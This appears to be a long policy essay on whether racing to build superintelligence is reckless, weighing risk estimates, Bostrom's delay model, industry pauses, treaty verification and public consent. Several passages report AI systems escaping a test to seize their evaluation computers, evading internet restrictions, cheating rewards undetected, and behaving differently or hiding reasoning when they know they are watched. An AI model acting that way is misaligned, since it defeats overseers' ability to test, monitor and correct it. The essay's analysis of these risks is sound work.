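If it turned out that Amodei privately put the chance at 0.1%, he would no longer be gambling with lives by his own estimate, but he would have frightened millions of people for profit. The risk itself would be the same. We would lose his testimony as evidence of it, but we would still have the survey and the tournaments. An insincere estimate could also be too low, since a chief executive who is about to sell shares has good reason to say 10% if he privately believes 40%.

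### What makes a risk reckless

The earlier definition of recklessness, knowingly disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, follows the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for state criminal laws. Under the code, ignoring the risk must also be a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation. A negligent person, by contrast, should have been aware of such a risk but wasn't. The definition is useful here as a moral comparison, which is separate from the question of whether any AI company has committed a crime.

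A sincere estimate shows that the person giving it is aware of a risk, even if the number is useless as a measurement. A developer who had never thought about the risk could at worst be negligent.

The code sets no percentage for "substantial", and the worse the harm would be, the less likely it has to be to count. A 2% chance of killing everyone would surely qualify, so it makes little difference here whether the right number is 2% or 25%.

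Under the code, recklessness depends mostly on whether the risk is "unjustifiable." An ambulance driver and a joyrider may run the same red light at the same speed and create the same danger, but only the joyrider is reckless. The code takes into account a person's purpose and the circumstances he knows about. An AI company can therefore point to the diseases it hopes to cure and to the rivals who would carry on without it. But believing its own reasons isn't enough, because the standard is what a law-abiding person would do.

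The ambulance driver's excuse also depends on her alternatives. If she could have taken a clear road and arrived a minute later with the patient in no worse condition, the illness doesn't justify running the red light. Likewise, a company that could safely go slower can't use urgency to excuse the risks of going faster.

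## Whether slowing down would lower the risk

Two people can agree that building superintelligence now would have a 10% chance of killing everyone and still disagree about whether to do it. Suppose one expects a few more years of safety research to cut the risk to 2%. She would think a company that hurries exposes everyone to eight percentage points of avoidable risk, and that the benefits don't justify hurrying because they would still arrive a few years later. If the other expects the risk to be about 10% whenever someone builds superintelligence, he would think waiting only means more people die of diseases it could have cured.

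A 10% risk of catastrophe is harder to defend if waiting could reduce it. How much waiting would help depends on how fast safety research lowers the risk and on whether other developers would wait too.

### Bostrom's model of delay

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it, then lets society choose the date. People keep dying of ordinary causes until the launch, while safety research lowers the chance that a launch kills everyone by a fixed proportion each year. If the risk starts at 20% and progress is 10% a year, the risk is 18% after one year and 16.2% after two. The table gives some of his results for the wait that maximises the life expectancy of people now alive.

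| Yearly fall in the risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now |
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Roughly speaking, another year's wait is worthwhile in this model as long as

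(current risk) × (proportion removed in a year) > (chance that a launch succeeds) × (share of people who die in a year).

In the model, waiting another year is worthwhile if the extra chance of survival it provides is greater than the share of people who would have lived to benefit from a launch today but die while waiting. If safety progress is very slow, the gain from waiting is small from the start, so it is better to launch early. If progress is very fast, the risk soon drops so low that there is little left to remove. Waits are longest when the initial risk is high and progress is fairly slow.

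Bostrom's assumption about death rates makes waiting look worse than it is. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average and the same chance of dying every year, so 2.5% die each year. The real figure is about 0.76%, because most people alive are young and will die decades from now. If the initial risk is 10%, Hubinger's figure, and safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year, waiting a year gains one percentage point. Deaths during that year take away 2.25 points at Bostrom's rate, so society should launch now, but only about 0.7 points at the real rate, so society should wait. If the initial risk is 20%, using the real death rate lengthens the best wait from eight months to roughly a decade.

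The answer also depends on how people value future years, quality of life and risk. For a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, discounting future years at 3% lengthens Bostrom's recommended wait from eight months to 2.6 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, he recommends launching immediately. Adding mild risk aversion to those two assumptions makes the recommended wait 1.1 years.

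Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Under many of the assumptions he tests, developers should move quickly to the point where they could launch such a system, then pause briefly before deploying it fully. A pause could be most useful then, because researchers would have the actual system to study. But it would not protect against a system that escapes during testing. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and took control of the computers running their own evaluation.

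Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. Paul Christiano describes one way this could happen in an interview quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026). He says a company that held back a very powerful model might well lose it, or the techniques for building it, to leaks or theft. The company would then face a rival with the same technology and perhaps less caution. Christiano concludes that companies need much better security before they can safely stop at the most dangerous point.

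### What a delay would have to achieve

A simpler calculation shows how much safer a delay would have to make superintelligence. If 0.76% of people die each year, a ten-year wait costs 7.3% of those now alive their chance to benefit. Let *d* be the share who die during the wait, *p* the risk of launching now and *q* the risk of launching later. Counting only people now alive, waiting pays if

(1 − d) × (1 − q) > 1 − p.

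A ten-year wait has to lower a 10% risk to below about 2.9%, because 1 − *q* has to exceed 0.90/0.927, or 97.1%.

| Length of the wait | Share who die meanwhile | A 10% risk must fall below | A 25% risk must fall below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.8% | 9.3% | 24.4% |
| 5 years | 3.7% | 6.5% | 22.1% |
| 10 years | 7.3% | 2.9% | 19.1% |
| 20 years | 14.2% | no level is low enough | 12.6% |

Someone who accepts Amodei's 25%, and takes it to mean extinction, should wait ten years if safety research in that time would remove about a quarter of the danger. For someone who accepts 10%, the research would have to remove nearly three-quarters of the danger to justify the same wait. A one-year delay is much easier to justify at either estimate, because it needs to lower the risk by only 0.6 or 0.7 percentage points.

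These figures assume that a successful launch would help everyone immediately, and that the benefit would be so large that the ordinary years people live while waiting hardly matter. They also treat an 85-year-old's chance to benefit as equal to a child's. If AI brought only modest medical gains, waiting would do less harm, since the people who died before the launch would have missed less. On the other hand, the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, and a pandemic or nuclear war that superintelligence could have prevented might kill many of them during a delay.

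The case for waiting is much stronger if future generations count. Ten years is a thousandth of a 10,000-year future, so a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers a 10% risk to 9.9%. If other threats carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year until superintelligence removes them, the delay has to lower the risk from AI to about 9% to make up for the added exposure. That is still far easier than reaching 2.9%. But if safety research achieved nothing, even someone who cared only about the distant future would have no reason to wait.

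### Is safety research keeping pace?

Unlike most people who give catastrophe estimates, Christiano ties his to a particular speed of development. He gave it in November 2026 in the first of three public lectures in Toronto, speaking for himself and not for OpenAI. In that lecture, transcribed in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he puts the chance of an AI takeover at "something like a coin flip" if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can. He hopes the real chance is much lower because he doesn't expect them to go quite that fast. But even with realistic policy responses, he thinks the risk "remains exceptionally high".

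He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals would control what happens on Earth and nobody could stop them. He thinks many people would probably die, but his coin-flip estimate is for a takeover, not for extinction. He also says that no such number, including his own, is based on a quantitative model or reference class.

Christiano believes that slowing down would lower the risk, but he gives no percentage for the slower path, so we can't tell how much of the 50% a delay would remove. In the Patel interview, he puts the chance of losing control over the next year closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers take no precautions that slow them down much. He thinks there is about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year at the current pace. He also doesn't expect the technology to slow down by itself. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely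 to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) quotes his second lecture, in which he sees "really no evidence" that it will in the next four years.

Christiano is pessimistic about safety because companies train models by rewarding high scores, which a model can often get by cheating. When developers penalise the cheating they catch, the model sometimes learns to cheat in ways they don't notice. Christiano calls the existing remedies "promising but partial". He would probably favour slowing down now, until companies have the security and oversight they need to stop later, whereas the pause in Bostrom's slogan comes near the end of development.

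Tests of Astra, which OpenAI released in September, support some of this worry. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, so good behaviour in a test was weaker evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. Researchers also read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but Astra wrote much less of it when they told it someone was reading. According to Rodriguez, OpenAI went ahead with the release even though the testers had said they were unable to judge the model's safety. Astra isn't a superintelligence, but developers would have to rely on similar tests to know when a more dangerous system was ready.

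#### The speed of capabilities

The evidence that AI capabilities are improving faster is stronger than the evidence on safety. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It reported on 5 November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025. The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI's help with the research. It was very unsure of that share, but confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause.

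METR relied partly on scores for well-defined tasks, which may exaggerate how much more useful the models have become, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic's staff gave far more dramatic answers in informal polls, saying the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, since a company may not speed up as much as its individual employees do. It saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident about that either.

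Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic removed much of the key evidence from the published report. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

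Anthropic's own reports have been a poor guide to the speed of its AI development. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a small, badly framed staff survey. In November METR found that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated how much development was speeding up, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, as saying she thinks Anthropic has already passed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. McCandlish has promised a report on where the company stands.

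If progress that used to take two years now takes one, safety researchers have half as long to prepare for each generation of models, unless their own work speeds up as much. That might happen, since AI can help with safety research too. But Christiano expects that people will soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow and will have to rely on AI systems to check other AI systems. A safety result is less reliable if it comes from a model that has learned to win approval by cheating.

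#### The missing measurement

No one has measured how fast safety research lowers the risk from superintelligence, although Bostrom's recommendations depend on that rate. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence suggests that progress so far is small. Under Bostrom's model, it is better to launch early if progress is very slow, which seems a perverse conclusion to draw from having no plan. That conclusion depends on the assumption that progress will stay slow permanently. A company could speed up safety work by moving its best researchers from making models stronger to making them safe, and a pause would be a good time to do that.

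Other approaches may work better. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, thinks he knows how to build a safe superintelligence. He told Wiblin (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, that even a 1% chance of something going very badly wrong is unacceptable to him, and that researchers should try several approaches because the stakes are so high. If he is right, a delay could achieve a great deal by giving researchers time to test his idea. Nobody has shown that his idea works for a superintelligence, but a developer who says waiting is pointless has to explain why it and every other approach will fail.

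### Would rivals slow down too?

A company's pause lowers the total risk only if its rivals don't use the time to overtake it. In 2026 many people in the industry began asking for a slowdown that would bind everyone.

In July more than 1,300 employees of American frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It called on the government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Fist and Khan, *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*). OpenAI and Anthropic posted messages of support, and Altman said the same day that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". The letter asked for the means to slow down later, so a company could endorse it without changing its plans. Fist and Khan, who work at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, also want governments to prepare now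 for a possible slowdown, because slowing down has real drawbacks and nobody knows yet whether it will be necessary.

Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asking companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could catch up. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace across the industry and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. The Indian news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier and promised to match that commitment, while Musk wrote, "Dario is right". The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* also lists Google DeepMind among the supporters, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump among the opponents. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary,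 ETV Bharat reported, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

#### The pauses of 2026

Some companies have paused parts of their work. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its own account, *Path to Astra*. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside hacking evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

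OpenAI paused again in September after an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions. The Press Trust of India reported that the company would stop all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any other work in which they used tools. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. According to Reuters, it also shelved the October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

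These pauses show that a company can sometimes stop first. OpenAI delayed its most important training run in the middle of a race and still released a leading model a few days after restarting the run. A company that says competition rules out even a few weeks' delay has to explain how OpenAI managed one.

These pauses are much weaker evidence that a company could wait for years. Most lasted only weeks and covered only some of the company's work. They mainly followed failures of the company's own systems, which any firm might want to fix before continuing. Outsiders had little way to check what had stopped, and nobody has shown that the pauses lowered the risk from later models. Rodriguez also points out that OpenAI's safety framework has, since 2025, allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

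METR's November report makes the declarations of support look even weaker. METR studied Anthropic from mid-August to late October, a period that includes Amodei's essay, and found that development was about twice as fast as before. This doesn't prove that Amodei was insincere, since models in training that autumn reflected earlier decisions and he was asking for a coordinated slowdown, not promising to slow down alone. But he controls Anthropic's speed more directly than any other part of the problem. His November proposal for legal speed limits would bind his rivals too. Until such a law exists, Anthropic's actions will be the best evidence of his intentions.

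#### China and verification

After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, Axios reported. The two governments planned another exchange by November. These plans suggest that China is willing to discuss the danger, but neither the channel nor the dialogue limits how fast either country builds AI. Shapira's list of the autumn's news in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright* also includes a Rest of World article headlined "China rejects Dario Amodei's call to slow AI development".

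Any agreement would need a way to catch cheating. Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the AI security firm Gladstone AI, says in an interview with Shapira, *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that the technology to verify China's compliance doesn't exist yet. He and his co-founder, Edouard Harris, interviewed arms control negotiators and concluded that a US-China treaty won't happen on the present course. Jeremie Harris says the Senate wouldn't ratify one, and he expects Trump and Xi to negotiate directly only after a rogue AI has killed many people.

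*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk based on research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a treaty under which an international body would monitor AI development and enforce a ban on large training runs. The talk acknowledges that inspectors would sometimes struggle to tell dangerous work from harmless work. The proposed penalties range from sanctions to destroying a violator's infrastructure, so a mistaken accusation could be dangerous.

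Limiting the pace may be even harder to verify than a complete stop. On ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still preferred pacing to a pause. Even with Anthropic's cooperation and access to its unreleased models, METR couldn't tell whether the company's development had sped up by 1.3 times or 3. An inspector given less access at a Chinese laboratory would be even less sure. Counting the chips in a data centre is easier, but a limit on chips alone might miss much of the speed-up. METR attributed most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI's help with research rather than to extra computing power.

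However, a government doesn't need to be certain that its rivals will comply before it tries to arrange a pause. As an invented example, suppose that launching now carries a 10% risk. A two-year pause would cut the risk to 5% if everyone complied, but raise it to 12% if a careless rival used the time to get ahead. About 1.5% of people would die of ordinary causes during the pause. Counting only people now alive, the pause is worth trying if the chance of compliance is above about 48%. If those deaths count for almost nothing beside humanity's whole future, the threshold falls to about 29%. Better inspection would raise the chance of compliance, and better security would limit the damage if someone cheated.

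## Whether the people at risk have agreed or would agree

Anyone who uses calculations like these to decide when to build superintelligence is choosing a risk for eight billion other people, whereas the patient in Bostrom's surgery analogy chooses only for herself. She can ask about the odds, get a second opinion and refuse the operation. If she accepts a 10% chance of dying, nobody else bears that risk. A surgeon who then operated on everyone else in the ward because she had consented would be committing a crime.

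When Bostrom published his paper, Jan Kulveit objected that the analysis left out the patient's own wishes. Bostrom replied that working out the trade-offs can inform the decision no matter who ought to make it, and that the actual decision process probably won't be especially legitimate. He is right that such a model could help a patient who has the final say, but the people at risk from AI don't have it, so a developer who acts on the model needs some other authority.

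People may have agreed to the risk through what they have said or done. If they haven't, a developer could argue that informed and reasonable people would agree, that people receive enough in return, or that a legitimate government has accepted the risk on their behalf.

### Agreement and its substitutes

To agree to a risk, a person has to know about it, have some way of refusing it and do something that means yes. Using AI doesn't meet these conditions. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe has accepted some terms of service, but that isn't the same as accepting a one-in-ten chance that AI kills her. She may also disapprove of how the companies behave. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,320 American adults in June and July, found that 63% of the heaviest users thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. About a fifth of the sample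 hadn't used AI in the previous month, so treating use as agreement wouldn't cover them.

In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), David Hume rejected a similar argument, that people consent to a government by continuing to live under it. He said we might as well claim that a man accepts a captain's authority by staying on board, although sailors carried him onto the ship asleep and he can leave only by jumping into the sea and drowning. The argument is even weaker for AI, because the people at risk have nowhere else to go.

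Hypothetical agreement can excuse a surgeon whose patient is unconscious and can't wait, but most of the people at risk from AI can be asked, and nobody has shown that the decision is too urgent to put to them. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin wrote that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". What people would accept can still help show that a policy is reasonable, and ex ante contractualists use it this way. But people would also have to prefer the policy to slower development, as Frick's principle requires.

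Compensation can sometimes replace agreement. A government may take a family's house to build a railway without the family's consent if it has legal authority, serves a public purpose and pays a fair price. Compensation for extinction would have to come beforehand, because nobody would be alive to receive it afterwards. It could take the form of a share in the companies' profits or a guarantee of the medicines they promise, but no company or government provides it.

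### People with different stakes

Informed and reasonable people would also disagree with one another, because some have far more to lose. In Bostrom's modest case, superintelligence gives each survivor 20 extra years, and the only alternative is never to build it. Building it then raises the life expectancy of a person with *L* years left if the risk is below 20 / (*L* + 20). The table applies this threshold to people at different stages of life, with and without Bostrom's 3% discount on future years.

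| Years left without superintelligence | Highest acceptable risk if all years count equally | Highest acceptable risk with the discount |
|---|---|---|
| 70 (a healthy ten-year-old) | 22% | 7% |
| 40 | 33% | 15% |
| 10 | 67% | 51% |
| 1 | 95% | 92% |

With the discount, a ten-year-old should refuse Hubinger's 10% risk, her parents should accept it, and her dying grandfather should accept almost any risk. At 25%, she should refuse even if all years count equally. If superintelligence gave everyone 1,400 years of life, the whole family should accept either risk. So the claim that reasonable people would all consent depends on that gain in lifespan.

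#### Children

Roughly three in ten of the people at risk are under 18, and adults have to decide for them. If a medical study might help a child but carries more than minimal risk, American rules require that the expected benefit to that child justify the risk, and that the balance of the two be at least as good as the available alternatives offer. Parents of a child with leukaemia could approve a dangerous treatment on those terms. The terms are harder to meet for a healthy child who could have the same medicine ten years later at a lower risk.

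#### Dissenters

If 90% of humanity voted to go ahead, the other 10% would still be 800 million people. Majorities regularly override minorities on taxes and roads. This is fair partly because the losers can win the next election, repeal the law or move abroad, all of which would be impossible after human extinction.

Some people would object to a halt too. A man with a year to live may lose his best hope if the majority prefers to wait, and a later vote to resume would come too late for him. His complaint is serious, but satisfying it would require other people to risk their lives for him. A dying patient can sometimes get permission to try an unproven drug, but that permission doesn't let him give the drug to his neighbours.

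#### People in other countries

The United States is home to most of the leading companies but only about 4% of the people at risk. A farmer in Malawi can't vote for Congress, and Congress hasn't passed a law that would let him sue over the risk. International law does cover some dangers that cross borders. In 1941 a tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, that had damaged farms in Washington State. It ruled that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury of that kind in another. The tribunal required clear and convincing evidence of the injury, which a catastrophe estimate doesn't provide. Still, if Canada couldn't permit damage to American crops, it is hard to see how the United States could accept a risk of death on behalf of Malawians.

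#### Future generations

Future people can't agree to anything, and imagining their answer is of limited help. If the gamble is taken, later generations will exist only if it succeeds, and they will then probably be glad that someone took it. Anyone who consulted only them would therefore approve almost any gamble. A trustee can't bet a child's inheritance at a casino on the grounds that the child would be grateful if the bet won. Waiting also leaves later generations free to build superintelligence themselves, as long as nothing else destroys them first.

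### The objection that nothing has unanimous consent

Defenders of AI development can point out that no large technology has ever had everyone's agreement. Cars, coal and electricity have all killed people who never accepted the danger. A rule that let one objector stop a technology would forbid almost everything, as would the veto that Hansson rejected for car journeys. Such a rule would also forbid bans on technology, because someone would object to those too.

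Societies commonly require broader agreement for decisions that matter more and are harder to undo. The US Congress can pass an ordinary law by a simple majority, but a constitutional amendment normally needs two-thirds of both houses and then three-quarters of the states. Most technologies also let societies change a policy that turns out badly. Governments that allowed lead in petrol later banned it, though too late for many of the people it had harmed. Extinction would leave nobody to change the policy, so the case for requiring developers to get broad, explicit agreement beforehand is about as strong as it could be.

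Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent. A few governments have exposed everyone to the danger of a war that could kill billions, without asking the rest of the world. The fact that they did so hardly shows that they were entitled to.

### What Americans tell pollsters

Polls can show whether people object, at least in the United States, where all the surveys below took place. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) covers a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. The Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and the Annenberg survey come from research centres. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) covers a poll by the Economist and YouGov. The polling firm behind Bryson Gillette's *Opinions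 on Advanced AI Development* (2025) worked for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

| Poll | Sample and date | Question or choices | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC (Los Angeles Times) | US adults, 24–28 September 2026 | AI is developing "too fast", "about right" or "too slow" | 64%, 27%, 8% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,320 US adults, 16 June–19 July 2026 | government has done "too little", "about the right amount" or "too much" to regulate AI | 68%, 22%, 8% |
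| Economist/YouGov (Tech Newsday) | Americans, May 2026 | the pace of AI development | 71% too fast |
| Pew Research Center | US adults, 17–23 February 2026 | AI is advancing "too quickly", "at about the right pace" or "too slowly" | 63%, 19%, 2% |
| Bryson Gillette, for the Future of Life Institute | 2,000 US adults, 29 September–5 October 2025 | how developers should proceed with superhuman AI | 30% never; 34% only once someone confirms it is safe and controllable; 16% through normal business or as fast as possible |

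The independent polls agree closely that most Americans think AI is moving too fast. But people can think that without refusing the trade Bostrom describes. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted in the Los Angeles Times, worries most about losing his job to self-driving trucks, and someone like him would count towards the 64% even if he thought extinction was impossible.

These questions don't measure what chance of extinction people would accept in return for cures or longer lives. A pollster could ask whether people would want companies to build superintelligence now, in ten years or never if it had a 10% chance of killing everyone and a 90% chance of curing most diseases. Asking this with extinction risks of 1%, 10% and 25% would reveal much more about consent than another question about pace.

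Some polls come closer by mentioning a drawback of caution. Fox News asked voters to choose between careful development to manage the risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China, and eight in ten chose careful development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a YouGov poll of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, found that Americans want to slow AI down but very few want to stop it completely, partly because of hopes for medicine.

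Bryson Gillette described superhuman AI to respondents as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", then asked about benefits and dangers separately. Of the respondents, 58% said that ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to build it, and 66% said that possible extinction was a good reason not to. At least 24% must have given both answers, and the results don't show which reason they found stronger.

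The 34% who would allow superhuman AI only after someone confirms that it is safe don't oppose the technology itself, and many of them would presumably accept a very small risk. But Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet suggests that nobody has met their condition. Together with the people who answered "never", they form a majority against building superhuman AI under present conditions.

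That majority should be treated with care because the wording favours caution. Few people would say they wanted a powerful machine before anyone had confirmed that it was safe. Some of the answers also conflict. Among people who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development, but even more supported slow and heavily regulated development, so some must have supported both.

#### Is the opposition informed?

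In the Bryson Gillette poll, 79% of those who knew most about current AI called possible extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those who knew least. A defender of the companies might say the public fears AI because it doesn't understand it, but this result points the other way. The scoring partly explains the gap, because respondents earned credit for knowing that AI can already deceive people, and anyone who knows that has more reason to worry.

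*Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception* (Mandel, 2023) compares public and expert fears about AI. In a survey of 912 college graduates, respondents put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 2%, while the AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament put it at 3%. By contrast, the public had worried far more about nuclear power than experts did. Graduates aren't the whole public, and these answers are old, but they don't suggest that ordinary people overestimate the danger relative to experts.

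Young people stand to lose more years of life, but their attitudes to AI only partly reflect this. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that 70% of people under 30 in the AP-NORC poll said AI was developing too fast, against 60% of those aged 60 and over. Young adults were also less likely to think AI would be good for medical research when the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked in February and March (43% of those under 30, compared with 63% of those over 65). But in the Bryson Gillette poll, the people most comfortable with letting superhuman AI go ahead tended to be young men. Young people may have several worries about AI, and the extra years they could lose may not be the main one.

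### Have governments accepted the risk?

Citizens let governments decide about many dangers for them. Such a decision can stand in for consent only if the government knows roughly what it is accepting and is free to refuse.

President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September, "We will only encourage superintelligence." Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that in the same speech he ordered officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", because "artificial" made it sound fake, and that he seemed unaware that "superintelligence" already had a specific meaning. If he thought he was just renaming the AI industry, he wasn't knowingly accepting a one-in-ten chance of extinction when he encouraged it.

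In June, Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* notes that Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before release. Trump has also signed orders to limit state regulation, as the Washington State broadcaster TVW reports. His administration has therefore chosen not to restrain developers and has discouraged states from doing so, which makes it partly responsible for the risk even if it never weighed that risk properly.

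On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. None of the reported terms states how much danger to the public is acceptable. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but nobody can enforce it in court. Better controls might well lower the risk, but they don't amount to permission from the people at risk, just as a hospital's agreement with its surgeons about hygiene doesn't let them operate on patients who haven't agreed.

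#### The bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) on 23 September, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version (H.R. 10538) the next day. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and safety rules, after which developers would need federal approval to deploy such systems. Advanced AI generally means systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, according to The Standard. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years.

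It is less clear how much the ban would cover. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a short summary by Sanders and Casar, includes any AI that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, which might describe systems that companies already sell. Their press release, printed in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, sets a higher threshold, AI that surpasses people in most domains. Both also cover AI capable of disempowering humanity.

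Several employees of leading AI companies support Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said of superintelligence that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

Neither version has become law. Both went to committees and will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027, unless it passes them first. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic co-sponsor, wants a pause and a ban to be the party's priority from its first day in charge. But most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, and overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds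 of each chamber.

#### Silence as permission

The absence of a ban gives AI companies legal permission to keep building, but it is poor evidence that anyone has accepted the risk. A legislature can fail to act because it approves, because its members can't agree, or because it has never discussed the subject. When Sanders introduced his bill, members of Congress were struggling to agree even on much milder rules, and they soon left to campaign for the midterms.

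The law also determines whether a company may go ahead when the government does nothing. An American drug company can't sell a new medicine until regulators approve it, but companies may build frontier AI by default. Congress never chose that default with extinction in mind, and the Sanders-Casar bill would reverse it.

The election is a rough guide to what voters want, though a better one than the inaction that came before it. Lau and colleagues see a mandate to deal with AI, citing an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. That question combines fear of superintelligence with complaints about construction near people's homes. Voters also disagree about who should oversee AI. In the Fox News poll, 28% chose the industry itself, 26% the states, 24% Congress and 11% the president.

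If the new Congress heard the estimates from the companies' own staff, debated a ban and voted it down, the companies could fairly say that Americans' elected representatives had accepted the risk. They couldn't say the same for the 96% of people exposed to it who live outside the United States.
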